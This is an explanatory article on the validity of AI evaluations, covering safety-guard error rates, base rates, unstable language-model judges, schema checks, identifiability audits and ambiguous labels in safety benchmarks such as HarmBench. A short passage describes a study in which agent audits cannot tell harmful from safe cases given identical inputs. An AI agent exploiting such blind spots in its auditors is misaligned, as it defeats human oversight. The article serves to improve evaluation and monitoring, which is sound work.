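# Instrument validity in AI evaluation: when a well-formed score does not measure the intended property

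## What does it mean for an AI evaluation to be valid?

An AI evaluation is a procedure that turns the behaviour of an AI system into a score. The most common kind is the benchmark, a set of test items with a rule for marking the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, and companies consult them when deciding whether to release a product. Benchmarks have also begun to appear in law. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) cites Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, under which benchmarks serve as indicators of whether a model carries systemic risk. In a safety evaluation, the score should track harm, such as how readily a chatbot explains how to build a bomb or how often a filter lets such an explanation through.

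An AI evaluation can be thought of as a measuring instrument that includes everything between the system's behaviour and the final number: the test items, the labels that record the correct verdict on each item, the harness (the software that feeds items to the system and stores its responses), the scorer, and the metric that combines hundreds of marks into one figure. The scorer may be a simple matching rule, a human rater, or a judge, which is a second language model instructed to grade the first one's outputs. A fault in any of these parts can change the score, and a reader can't detect the fault from the score alone.

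People often confuse the score, the intended property and the claim. The score is a number, such as 15 out of 20 competition problems solved. The intended property is what the evaluator wants the score to measure, such as mathematical reasoning or resistance to harmful requests. Psychologists call this kind of property a construct because it can't be observed directly and has to be inferred from outward signs. The claim is what someone concludes from the score. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This result gives decent support to the claim that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the system reasons about mathematics like a human expert, since human reasoning also draws on common sense and adaptability, which Olympiad problems hardly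 test. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against discarding an evaluation because it doesn't support a broad claim, since it may still support a narrower one.

### A guard and its 220 test cases

A guard is a program that reads each answer a language model is about to give and either releases it to the user or blocks it. In this example, which is ordinary except that the numbers are invented, the guard's makers test it on 220 answers, 200 unsafe and 20 safe. Each answer is either safe or unsafe and is either released or blocked, so there are four possible outcomes.

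| | Guard blocks | Guard releases |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer (200 cases) | correct block: 190 | miss: 10 |
| Safe answer (20 cases) | false refusal: 2 | correct release: 18 |

The miss rate is the share of unsafe cases that the guard releases, here 10 of 200, or 5%. The false-refusal rate is the share of safe cases that it blocks, here 2 of 20, or 10%. The two rates have separate denominators, so the 200 unsafe cases provide no information about false refusals.

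Many guards give each answer a suspicion score and block everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the guard block more answers, both harmful and harmless, so misses tend to fall and false refusals tend to rise. A single pair of error rates therefore describes the guard at only one threshold.

The base rate is the share of unsafe cases among all cases. In the test it is 200 out of 220, or 91%, but in real traffic it is very different. Suppose that 1% of real answers are unsafe and that both error rates stay the same. Out of 10,000 answers, the guard then blocks 95 of the 100 unsafe ones and 990 of the 9,900 safe ones. In the test, 99% of the blocked answers were unsafe (190 of 192), but in use only about 9% would be (95 of 1,085), even though the guard has not changed. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, combined benchmark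 failure rates with estimates of how common the relevant requests are in the real world, and found that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in the deployment risk those scores imply.

Both error rates are also estimates from a sample. The upper confidence bound is the highest error rate compatible with the data at a given confidence level. At 95% confidence, the guard's miss rate could be as high as about 8%, close to the observed 5%, but its false-refusal rate could be as high as about 28%. With only 20 safe cases, we can't tell whether the guard blocks one legitimate answer in ten, which may be tolerable, or more than a quarter of them, which probably isn't.

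### Five questions about a score

Someone who receives the guard's results can put five questions to them, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Did a record arrive for every case?
2. Does each record fit the schema, meaning the agreed format?
3. Does the score repeat when someone runs the test again?
4. Does the score respond to the intended property, so that it moves when the property changes?
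5. Does the score support the particular claim?

A yes to any of these questions does not answer the next one. All 220 records can arrive with half of the verdicts blank. A schema check, which automatically tests whether a record is complete and correctly formed, will catch the blanks but not a wrong verdict in the right format. A judge that picks "safe" or "unsafe" at random produces complete, correctly formed records, but its score changes from one run to the next.

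Repeatability, which psychologists call reliability, is easily mistaken for validity. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that "without valid measures even replicable results are uninformative." If we replaced the random judge with one that marks every answer of more than 500 words as unsafe, each rerun on the same answers would yield the same labels and the same score, but the score would reflect the answers' length rather than their safety.

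Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe a real example, an exam called Interpretation of Data that was meant to measure reasoning skills. An analysis of its items showed that scores also depended strongly on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item was about. Such a habit can be quite stable, which helps make the scores stable too. Similarly, a guard that blocks every answer, whatever it says, gets 200 of the 220 cases right on every run, an accuracy of 91%. The guard in the table, which does read the answers, gets 208 right, or 95%. Cronbach and Meehl add that whether stability counts for or against a test depends on whether the theory says the property should have stayed stable.

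The best way to find out whether a score responds to its property is often to change the property deliberately and see whether the score changes. For example, an evaluator can weaken the guard by removing a whole category of harm from its instructions, then check whether the miss rate goes up. Cronbach and Meehl cite an early case in which the psychologist Porteus found that patients who had undergone brain operations did worse on his maze test but not on conventional verbal tests. He argued from this that the maze test was the better measure of planfulness.

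A test may also stop distinguishing between systems as they improve. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), the toxicity benchmark RealToxicityPrompts could no longer distinguish several versions of GPT by 2023, yet researchers still used it widely beyond 2024. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) describe an analysis of 60 popular benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the top models' scores had bunched together. Bunching does not prove a benchmark invalid, as they note, but it makes a small gap in scores weaker evidence of a real difference between models.

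Finally, a score may be accurate and informative and still not support the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes its example from self-driving cars. For years California required companies that tested such cars on public roads to report their mileage and every disengagement, which is when the automated system stops driving and a human takes over. These reports are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because each company chose its own routes, vehicles and testing strategies, and a low disengagement rate may reflect easy streets. Federal crash reports are also hard to compare, because a fleet that drives more miles has more opportunities to crash and the reports do not adjust for mileage. Both datasets serve the monitoring purposes for which agencies collect them. The paper contrasts them with an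 analysis of 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with no human at the wheel, which compared crashes with a benchmark for human drivers. That analysis accounts for mileage, though its conclusion applies only to the kinds of road and conditions it covered.

The guard's 5% miss rate has the same limits. It supports a claim only about unsafe answers like the 200 in the test, at the threshold the makers used. Showing that the product is safe would take much more evidence.

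### Where the idea of validity comes from

The vocabulary of validity comes from psychological testing. Cronbach and Meehl's article grew out of an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what researchers should investigate before a test is published. This was straightforward for tests with a criterion. For example, an employer who uses a block-manipulation test can compare the scores with later job performance. The committee introduced the term "construct validity" for the harder cases, where no criterion or agreed list of contents fully defines the quality being tested. Safety is surely one of these, since we have no independent measure of harmfulness to check a benchmark against.

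Cronbach and Meehl illustrate validation with an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation alone needs no defence, but a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety does. The test might instead measure academic ambition, if ambitious students sweat more when they fail. The investigator therefore looks for evidence that would distinguish the two explanations. The scores turn out to correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which should be related to ambition. This makes the anxiety explanation more likely and the ambition explanation less so, though Cronbach and Meehl would never call the first proven. They concluded that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," an idea that later writers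 built on.

Forty years later, Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, identified two main threats to the inferences people draw from a test. A test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the property. The guard's test would have this fault if all 200 unsafe answers were blunt and in English, while real users also write in Turkish or frame their requests as fiction. A test may also measure something besides the property. If every unsafe answer in the set happens to contain the word "poison", a guard that only searches for that word will score well. Messick thought both threats are present in every assessment, so the practical question is how much of each a given test has. He also extended validity to the actions people take based on a score.

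Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this into a procedure. The evaluator states the proposed interpretation and use as an argument, including each inference and assumption between the test responses and the conclusion, then checks whether the argument is complete and its steps plausible. Kane treats validity as a property of the interpretation and use, not of the test or its scores by themselves. For example, the guard's 220 cases might be adequate for deciding which of two guards misses fewer unsafe answers, but they would be a poor basis for deciding whether to install the guard on a medical advice line, where a blocked answer can itself do harm and only 20 cases bear on how often that happens.

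Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that the interpretation-centred view of validity is not universal, though several professional organisations endorse it. In an older and simpler sense, a test is valid if it measures what it purports to measure. In terms of the five questions, validity in the older sense depends mostly on whether the score responds to the property, and the newer sense adds whether the score supports the claim. Anyone who has to decide about a guard needs both answers, so the dispute matters less here than it does in psychology.

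### How much evidence of validity do benchmarks offer?

Two recent reviews give some idea, and both found less than one would hope. The larger one, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), covers language-model benchmarks in general. It started from 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. A small language model then screened out ineligible papers, which left 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer recorded how the benchmark defined its target, chose its items, scored the answers and justified its claims.

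Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The rest give readers no help in judging whether a second run would reverse a two-point lead of one model over another. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers, but the standard was fairly low, since the reviewers counted papers whose authors suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness", a typical target of alignment benchmarks, as an example.

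The review's own figures also need scrutiny. Two reviewers coded the same paper in only 46 cases, and their agreement averaged a moderate 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. It would be safer to remember "a small minority" and "about half" than the exact figures.

Yu and colleagues reviewed safety benchmarks, defining safety broadly to include bias, privacy and resistance to attack. They searched the main machine-learning, language and AI-ethics venues as well as preprints, and coded the benchmarks in batches, with a second author cross-checking each assignment. After 160 benchmarks, further batches of 10 to 15 revealed no new patterns, but they continued to 210 to make sure. This is a sensible way to find out what kinds of weakness exist, but it is less suited to estimating how common each one is, because sampling stops when new patterns stop appearing.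 Yu and colleagues reply that the patterns appeared consistently across different areas of safety well before that point. Even so, their percentages directly describe only these 210 benchmarks, and applying them to the whole field is an extrapolation.

Of the 210, 79% rely wholly or mainly on the proportion of cases that a system passes or fails, and 89% use a fixed set of data. Almost all (94%) acknowledge uncertainty somewhere, but typically in a disclaimer. Only 38% tie their definitions or proxies to an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. Even careful work can leave uncertainty out of the reported scores. AIR 2024, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues examine in detail, draws its risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, and its developers found good agreement between the judge and human raters. But they reported refusal rates, including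 one of 89%, as single figures without a confidence interval.

A benchmark with no published validation may still measure its intended property well, but its users have no way to know. Bean and colleagues concede that their sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which might be better or worse. The reviews show that readers cannot assume a safety score is valid just because it appeared in a respectable venue.

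Four faults can make a safety score invalid even when every record arrives and passes its format check. If the labels are ambiguous, the score depends on how the evaluator interpreted "unsafe". If the baseline releases nothing harmful, a new guard has no misses to prevent, so the comparison cannot show whether the guard works. If the test misses the range of difficulties or thresholds where the actual decision lies, good and bad systems score alike. And if there are too few safe cases, a guard can appear to refuse rarely while it blocks a quarter of the legitimate answers.

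## How can every record pass its format checks while the measurement fails?

Suppose a judge labels the guard's 220 test answers and writes one record for each. The usual format is JSON, which pairs field names with values, and a record might look like this:

`{"case": 17, "verdict": "safe", "reason": "general chemistry"}`

The schema for these records lists the required fields, the type of each value (a number for the case, text for the reason) and, for some fields, the permitted values. The verdict, for example, must be "safe" or "unsafe". A schema check compares every record with these rules, and a count confirms that there are 220 records. Neither step involves reading the answers. If answer 17 explains how to make nerve gas but its recorded verdict is "safe", the record is wrong, and it still passes because "safe" is a permitted value.

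Many AI providers now enforce the schema while the model is writing. In its developer guide *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI promises that the model will not omit a required field or invent a value outside the permitted list, though a refusal or a length limit can still cut the output short. *ClaimDB* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims against databases, describes a common method in which software turns the schema into a grammar and, at each step, blocks every token (a word or piece of a word) that would break it. ClaimDB has three labels, so a model that only guesses will still return valid labels and get about a third of them right.

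*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested four open models on converting 300 restaurant orders into records, using a seven-item menu and an exact correct record for each order. With the schema enforced, every record from all four models was valid, but the share with the right content was 81.3% for the strongest model, 36.0% and 30.7% for the next two, and 2.0% for the weakest. In one case, a customer asked for no dairy and then for cheese sauce on the fries, and the model accepted the order with the cheese. Another model accepted an order for satay noodles from a customer with a peanut allergy.

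Li's standard is strict, since a record that omits a default size counts as wrong. The share of cases in which the model accepted an order it should have refused or queried is a more lenient measure, and it ranged from zero for the strongest model to 41.7% for the weakest. The menu was artificial and three of the models were small, so the rates are weak evidence about any real restaurant. But *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), a larger comparison, also found this gap. Even models whose records fitted the schema more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of individual values wrong.

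Enforcing the schema can make errors harder to notice. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) compared asking small models for JSON with forcing them to produce it. Forcing gave more valid records, but it also moved errors into well-formed wrong answers. A program can ask the model to try again when it can't read a record, but a wrong answer in the right format triggers no retry.

### A judge that failed its stability tests

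Li could count the errors because there was an answer key. Evaluators who use a language model as the judge often do so because no key exists, and clean logs may then be their only sign that the measurement worked. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, show that clean logs can be weak evidence of this. They wanted to know whether a model can predict from a partly finished solution whether the final answer will be correct. They first required their judge to pass stability tests, with pass marks fixed in advance. The judge failed, so they never tested the original question.

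Zhu and Zhang had one model write four solutions to each arithmetic problem and used a program to check the final answers exactly. The judge saw the problem and the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a solution's steps, and its output gave a probability that the final answer was right. They ranked the four solutions by these probabilities. In the main run of 80 problems, they repeated a tenth of the measurements and compared the original and repeated rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They required a median of at least 0.90 and got 0.400.

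A later version of the judge ranked ten solutions at once. Zhu and Zhang resent 100 of the original requests, byte for byte, at least 24 hours later. The judge returned the same complete ranking in 78% of cases, below the 99% minimum they had required.

| | Repeat within one run | Replay the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Calls answered | 3,312 of 3,312 | 100 of 100 |
| Records in the valid format | 1,496 of 1,496 pairs | 100 of 100 |
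| Sample behind the result | 31 groups of four solutions | 100 pairs of rankings |
| Required agreement | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Observed agreement | 0.400 | 0.78 |

In the replay, the hash of each request (a short code that changes if any character changes) matched the plan, and the model name and other details that the provider returned were the same on both days, so these checks revealed no technical fault. Across the project, Zhu and Zhang logged 52,988 request attempts, of which 52,574 received a response, 413 failed in transmission and one left no record of its outcome. They warn against treating this total as the sample size, since the two verdicts rest on 31 groups and 100 pairs. These samples are small but large enough to support the verdicts, because the tests failed by wide margins. In the first test, 29 of the 31 groups fell below the required 0.90.

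### Why the rankings changed

One cause of failure was the choice of answer letters. In the earliest version, the judge answered A or B. Zhu and Zhang swapped which letter meant "correct" on the repeats. A judge that responded only to the solutions would have produced the same ranking, but the median correlation was −0.632, so swapping the letters tended to reverse the ranking. Even so, all 1,494 successful replies were exactly one permitted letter.

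The judge's preference for a letter was about as strong as the signal it was supposed to measure. The preference also differed between correct and incorrect solutions, so subtracting a constant would not have removed it. Zhu and Zhang therefore asked each question twice, with the letters swapped, and averaged the two results. The preference persisted in later runs, but most of it cancelled out. They first estimated the size of the preference from 136 pairs, in an analysis they call exploratory, and the 1,496 pairs of the main run gave a similar figure.

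The version that scored 0.400 already had this correction. Its individual probabilities were stable, with a typical change of 0.0067 between repeats, well inside the limit of 0.03. But in a typical group, the smallest gap between two neighbouring solutions was about 0.0000000003, some twenty million times smaller than that change. The probabilities were therefore stable enough to use individually, but they could not reliably rank solutions this close together. Twelve of the 32 repeated groups also contained exact ties, and one had no defined correlation, which is why the result rests on 31.

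The gaps were this small because of how Zhu and Zhang designed the task. The model that wrote the solutions got 78.1% of them right, and only about 16% of the problems had both correct and incorrect solutions, so the rest had no difference in correctness to rank. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge this and say that judges may do much better when the candidates clearly differ. Their results also suggest this, since the median correlation was 0.769 when the judge saw half of each solution but zero when it saw a quarter, before the solutions had diverged. The correlation was also zero when the judge saw the full solutions and its probabilities had bunched at the extremes.

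The remaining cause was the service that ran the model. Identical requests produced different rankings. The 22 changed rankings came from 16 of the 25 problems, so a single odd request can't explain them. Commercial services usually process requests from several customers together, and the size of the batch can slightly alter the arithmetic inside the model, enough to reverse the order of two options that are almost tied. Zhu and Zhang find this explanation consistent with their results but can't confirm it from outside the service.

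Rankings magnify such small changes, because one swap among ten solutions breaks an exact match. Of the 22 rankings that changed in the 100 replays, half differed only by a swap of two neighbours. The judge's top choice stayed the same in 95 replays, and 98.6% of all pairs of solutions kept their order. Zhu and Zhang could have called the judge almost perfectly stable if they had chosen their measure after seeing the data, but they had ruled this out in advance. Still, someone who needs only the top choice could reasonably care more about the 95% than about the 78% of rankings that matched exactly.

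### Remedies that did not work

Zhu and Zhang at first blamed the 24-hour wait and called the problem "overnight drift". To test this, they sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. The median agreement was 0.805 between runs on the same day and 0.800 between runs on different days, so the wait made almost no difference. Over five more days, the figures were 0.815 and 0.810 respectively. One of those days was less stable, at 0.78, and nothing they had recorded beforehand distinguished it from the others.

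Changing providers did not help either. Four providers had median same-day agreement between 0.74 and 0.88. Some providers return a "fingerprint" with each reply, a code that identifies the system that produced it, but an unchanged fingerprint does not guarantee an unchanged instrument. DeepSeek returned the same fingerprint throughout, and its agreement was still only 0.879.

They also tested a model on a private server, with software designed to make results independent of batch size. Among well-formed replies, complete rankings disagreed 1.28% of the time when the server was otherwise idle and 10.75% of the time when eight other streams of requests were running, an 8.4-fold increase. This test of one model on one server shows that a heavy load can produce as much instability as the commercial services had, but it doesn't show that load caused theirs.

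Averaging more samples reduces noise, but it can't create a difference between tied solutions. For the near-tied solutions, Zhu and Zhang simulated a design with up to 500 samples per measurement, or 748,000 calls in all, and it never passed the 0.90 test in 500 attempts. Combining several complete rankings looks more promising for the ten-solution judge. In another simulation, two independent sets of five combined rankings agreed exactly 98% of the time.

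Even a stable ranking might not measure what its users want. In a separate test, Zhu and Zhang inserted arithmetic errors of known size into solutions. The judge ranked the correct solution above the flawed one in about 88% of 3,060 comparisons. But its success depended mainly on the type of error, and for most types it did not improve as the error grew, so its rankings are a poor guide to how wrong a solution is. With the largest off-by-one errors, it preferred the correct solution in only a third of 36 comparisons, which is worse than chance.

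It is unclear how much of this applies to a guard, because the evidence on letters and near-ties comes from one family of judge models and one kind of arithmetic problem. A guard probably labels bomb instructions "unsafe" far more consistently than a judge orders ten similar solutions. Its labels are more likely to vary on answers near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where a small change can flip them. An evaluator could check this by having the guard label the same answers several times. Zhu and Zhang say that a small pilot of this kind would have shown them that their pass marks were unattainable.

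### An assessment that penalised the absence of tools

Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026), in *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment*, examined an instrument that scores other models' answers on nine dimensions, such as hallucination control and tool execution. For each dimension, a judge model gives six marks from 1 to 5, and the average of the six is the score. If all six marks reflect the same quality, they should tend to rise and fall together. The usual test of this is Cronbach's alpha, which for six marks is

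alpha = 6/5 × (1 − S/T),

where S is the sum of the variances of the individual marks and T is the variance of their total. When the marks are unrelated, T equals S and alpha is 0. When they move together perfectly and vary equally, alpha is 1. A negative value means that the marks tend to move against each other. Doleh and colleagues required at least 0.70.

Doleh and colleagues conclude that "a well-formed JSON schema does not imply a valid instrument." In an early batch of 599 answers, two dimensions had alphas of 0.008 and 0.026, which they later attributed to malformed records with missing or extra marks. After they enforced the schema, a new batch of 300 contained no malformed records, and in a further analysis of 594 answers the two alphas rose to 0.538 and 0.527. But in the same analysis "cognitive load", which is meant to measure whether an answer keeps its information manageable,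 had an alpha of −0.152. Its six marks were in the right format but almost unrelated to one another. Only two of the nine dimensions reached 0.70.

The tool-execution dimension had a different fault. In one condition, Doleh and colleagues deliberately gave the models no tools, and the judge marked the answers down for not using any. The average score was 3.02 out of 5. The researchers then rewrote the questions so that not using an unavailable tool no longer counted as a failure, and the average in a larger batch was 4.78. Most of that rise presumably came from the new questions. Before the revision, the dimension's alpha was 0.758, which is above the threshold. The six marks were consistent because several of them shared the same mistake, which a test of internal consistency can't detect.

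The revision also made scores cluster so close to the maximum that they no longer differed between simple and complex tasks. After seven rounds of revision, all nine dimensions had alphas of at least 0.77, which is a real improvement in consistency but weaker evidence that the scores measure the qualities they are named after. The same model gives all six marks, which may by itself make them agree, and the researchers rewrote questions partly because those questions did not fit with the others. They also have not yet compared matched answers with and without tools, the comparison that would matter most for tool execution.

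### A rule-based checker with one-sided errors

Fixed rules avoid the random variation of a language-model judge because a program that counts list items gives the same count every time. Yuan (2026), in *Logical AI OS*, used fixed rules to check whether answers to Chinese prompts followed explicit requests, such as a maximum length or a number of items. When an answer failed, the system asked the model to repair it. Yuan then had two AI models audit 214 of the checker's verdicts.

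The errors were concentrated in requests about an answer's structure, such as the number of items or the presence of a title. The original checker had marked 94 of the sampled requests as "violated", but the first auditor judged only 30 of those verdicts correct. In 49 cases the checker had measured the answer wrongly, for example by not counting a numbered list as a list, or by treating the traditional and simplified forms of a Chinese word as different words. In the other 15, the system had misread what the user asked for. A sample of 60 "kept" verdicts contained no measurement errors. The mistakes therefore mostly made the models appear to follow instructions less often than they did, and a larger sample would not have corrected this bias.

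Yuan corrected the checker, including how it counted length, and rescored the same answers. The number of prompts on which one 7-billion-parameter model satisfied every request rose from 186 to 209 out of 329. The benefit of the repair system for that model fell from 81 additional prompts to 54 but remained statistically significant. With the original checker, patching the faulty part of an answer beat rewriting the whole answer by 17 cases to 6 (p = 0.035). With the corrected checker, the count was 15 to 6 (p = 0.078), above the 0.05 limit for significance that Yuan had set in advance.

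The audit also has weaknesses. One auditor was a Claude model that had also helped with the research, and the other was a GPT model. In 187 of the 214 cases, they agreed on whether the checker was right. Yuan settled questions of principle but did not check individual verdicts. It seems safest to read "30 of 94" as "about a third, according to one AI auditor". The corrected checker got 173 of 176 verdicts right, but these were the same cases Yuan had used to correct it, so its accuracy on new answers is unknown.

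### When no score can separate two systems

A better judge or better rules might have fixed most of the problems above, but sometimes the test doesn't collect the information that any judge would need. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, propose a "protocol-level identifiability audit" to check for this before running a model.

The demonstration uses small logic problems whose answer is true, false or unknown. For example, if every engineer at a firm has insurance and Ana is an engineer there, then "Ana has insurance" is true. If we replace the fact about Ana's job with an irrelevant one, the answer becomes unknown. If we instead keep that fact and add that Ben is tall, the answer is still true. The test is meant to measure whether a system changes its answer when an edit changes the correct answer, and keeps it otherwise. This must hold regardless of which letter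 stands for each answer, and whether the evaluator reads the model's written choice or the probabilities it assigns to the options.

Luo and colleagues wrote seven simple artificial systems, or policies. One has the property, and the other six lack it in different ways. For example, one never changes its answer, and another changes it after any edit. The team then counted how many of the seven a test could tell apart as it recorded more kinds of response.

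| What the test records | Groups it can tell apart | Flawed policies that look like the ideal one |
|---|---|---|
| The original question only | 1 | 6 |
| Also an edit that changes the answer | 2 | 3 |
| Also an edit that doesn't | 3 | 2 |
| Also a second way of reading the answer | 5 | 1 |
| Also all six ways of assigning letters | 7 | 0 |

When the test uses only the original question, all seven policies give the same response, so they fall into one group. The last row guards against the problem Zhu and Zhang had with A and B, since a policy that works only with certain letters looks ideal unless the test changes them.

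Let τ(h) be the value of the property in system h, and let O be the set of responses that the test records. The test can determine τ if and only if every pair of systems with different values of τ differs somewhere in O. If two systems have different values but give identical responses, any formula applied to those responses will produce the same result for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. Conversely, if every such pair differs somewhere, each pattern of responses belongs to only one value of τ, and the evaluator can look it up. This argument doesn't depend on sample size, so asking the original kind of question a million times would still leave the seven policies in one group.

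The remedy can take few measurements. The full design records 36 combinations of question, letters and reading method, but Luo and colleagues found that two well-chosen combinations are enough to separate the ideal policy from the six flawed ones. This holds only for the policies on their list. A real model might fail in a way they didn't list, so the audit can prove a test inadequate more easily than adequate.

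The missing observations also mattered for real models. Two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters answered 62.0% of the original questions correctly, but met all the conditions for responding properly to the edits only 32.4% of the time. A test with only the original questions would have missed this difference. The two kinds of edit also differed in wording and length, so the lower figure doesn't isolate the effect of a change in meaning.

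*Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) applies the same reasoning to audits of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. It simulated 272 pairs of cases, each with one safe and one harmful case that gave the auditor exactly the same inputs. Because the inputs were identical, each of nine audit procedures necessarily returned the same result for both cases in every pair. A monitor that could also observe fresh outcomes classified all 544 cases correctly after 20,000 attempted observations of each. The cases were synthetic and built to be indistinguishable to the auditor, so they don't show how often real audits face this problem.

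A perfect guard and a program that blocks everything would both block all 200 unsafe answers in the guard's test, so no metric computed from those 200 results can distinguish them. Adding another thousand unsafe answers would not help, but adding one safe answer would, because the perfect guard would allow it and the other program would block it.

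## What does a safety score mean when the labels are ambiguous?

A single safe answer can distinguish a perfect guard from a program that blocks everything, but only if people agree that the answer is safe. They often disagree, and labels can fail in other ways too.

A label can be wrong, like the "safe" verdict on the nerve-gas answer, which any competent rater would correct. Raters can also disagree about a label. If an answer tells a worried parent which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed, one rater may see a safety warning and another a recipe, and they may still disagree after discussing it. Even correct, undisputed labels can also correlate with something other than safety, as when the word "poison" happens to appear in every unsafe answer.

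Evaluators can find most wrong labels by rereading the examples, and most disputed ones by adding a second rater. Neither check would reveal the problem with "poison", because everyone would agree on every label. To find that problem, evaluators have to look for shortcuts deliberately.

### Agreement beyond chance

Evaluators often report the percentage of cases that two raters labeled the same way. This percentage can be high even when the raters disagree about the cases that matter. Suppose two people label the guard's 220 answers, and each calls 200 unsafe and 20 safe. If they pick entirely different answers as safe, they still agree on 180 of the 220, or 82%.

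Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement we would expect if each rater handed out the same numbers of labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. Here p_e is (200/220)² + (20/220)², or 0.835, so 82% agreement is slightly worse than chance and kappa is −0.10. If the raters have 10 safe answers in common instead, they agree on 91% of the cases, but kappa is still only 0.45. At least one of them calls 30 answers safe, and they agree on just 10 of those 30. The guard's false-refusal rate depends on exactly these answers.

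When the labels have an order, such as harmful, ambiguous and safe, evaluators can use a weighted kappa, which penalises confusing harmful with safe more heavily than confusing harmful with ambiguous. But when almost every case has the same label, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements can pull kappa close to zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement beside the chance-corrected figures, which seems the best practice.

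*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examined 55 papers, mostly on the evaluation of AI agents, and found no chance-corrected agreement statistic in 26 of them. That 47% is not an estimate for the whole field, because Caban chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure and five of them had no ratings of their own. Omitting the statistic can hide poor agreement. In one study Caban cites, an automatic grader that looked for matching text agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.049, while two humans agreed with each other at 0.835.

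### When ambiguous cases decide the ranking

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on 100 dangerous requests each and labels each response unsafe, safe or ambiguous. Model A gives 10 unsafe, 70 safe and 20 ambiguous responses. Model B gives 15 unsafe, 80 safe and 5 ambiguous responses. The violation rate, which is the share of unsafe responses, depends on how the evaluator treats the ambiguous ones.

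| Treatment of ambiguous responses | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 10% | 15% | A |
| Leave out | 12.5% | 15.8% | A |
| Count as half a violation | 20% | 17.5% | B |
| Count as unsafe | 30% | 20% | B |

If a share w of the ambiguous responses is really unsafe, and w is the same for both models, A's violation rate is 10 + 20w percent and B's is 15 + 5w percent. The rates are equal when w is one third, so A is safer below that value and B is safer above it. With only 100 responses per model, chance could also explain the differences, but even in a larger sample with the same proportions, the ranking would still depend on w.

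In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) found reversals like this in practice. They ran five benchmarks on 26 small language models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. For the four benchmarks that measure safety, they scored each response as 0 (harmful), 0.5 (ambiguous) or 1 (safe). One of these, HarmBench, consists of 400 harmful requests, and its judge gives 0.5 to a response that neither complies nor explicitly refuses.

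For 16 of the models, two judges (GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) labelled the same responses. On HarmBench they gave the same label in 75% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.56. The full counts for the 6,400 responses are more informative:

| | Llama: harmful | Llama: ambiguous | Llama: safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: harmful | 234 | 196 | 2 |
| GPT-4o: ambiguous | 502 | 2,594 | 437 |
| GPT-4o: safe | 261 | 233 | 1,941 |

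The judges gave opposite labels, one harmful and one safe, to only 4% of the responses. For another 21%, one judge chose "ambiguous" and the other didn't. But most of their agreement was on responses that both labeled ambiguous or both labeled safe. Of the 1,195 responses that at least one judge labeled harmful, both labeled only 234 harmful, about a fifth. GPT-4o labeled 7% of responses harmful and Llama labeled 16%, so anyone who quotes a HarmBench rate for these models also has to say which judge produced it.

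The judges agreed more often on Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short and obviously dangerous requests. Their labels matched in 81% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.70, and one judge labeled only 6% of the responses ambiguous and the other 3%. But they also contradicted each other outright more often, in 11% of cases, so a benchmark with few ambiguous labels can still leave a lot of doubt about which responses are harmful.

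Shaik and colleagues then recomputed the rankings from the same responses, counting each ambiguous one as 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 instead of 0.5, or leaving it out. On HarmBench, where GPT-4o had called 55% of the responses ambiguous, a model's rank varied by an average of 7.4 places with GPT-4o's labels and 4.5 with Llama's. On Simple Safety Tests, it varied by about one place on average with either judge's labels.

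### Why ambiguity partly reflects poor writing

Many of the ambiguous responses were probably poorly written text rather than borderline advice. If a small model answers a request for bomb instructions with repetitive nonsense, it has neither helped nor refused, so 0.5 is a correct label. But the label reflects the model's poor writing, and a later version that writes better may get a different safety score even if it is equally willing to help.

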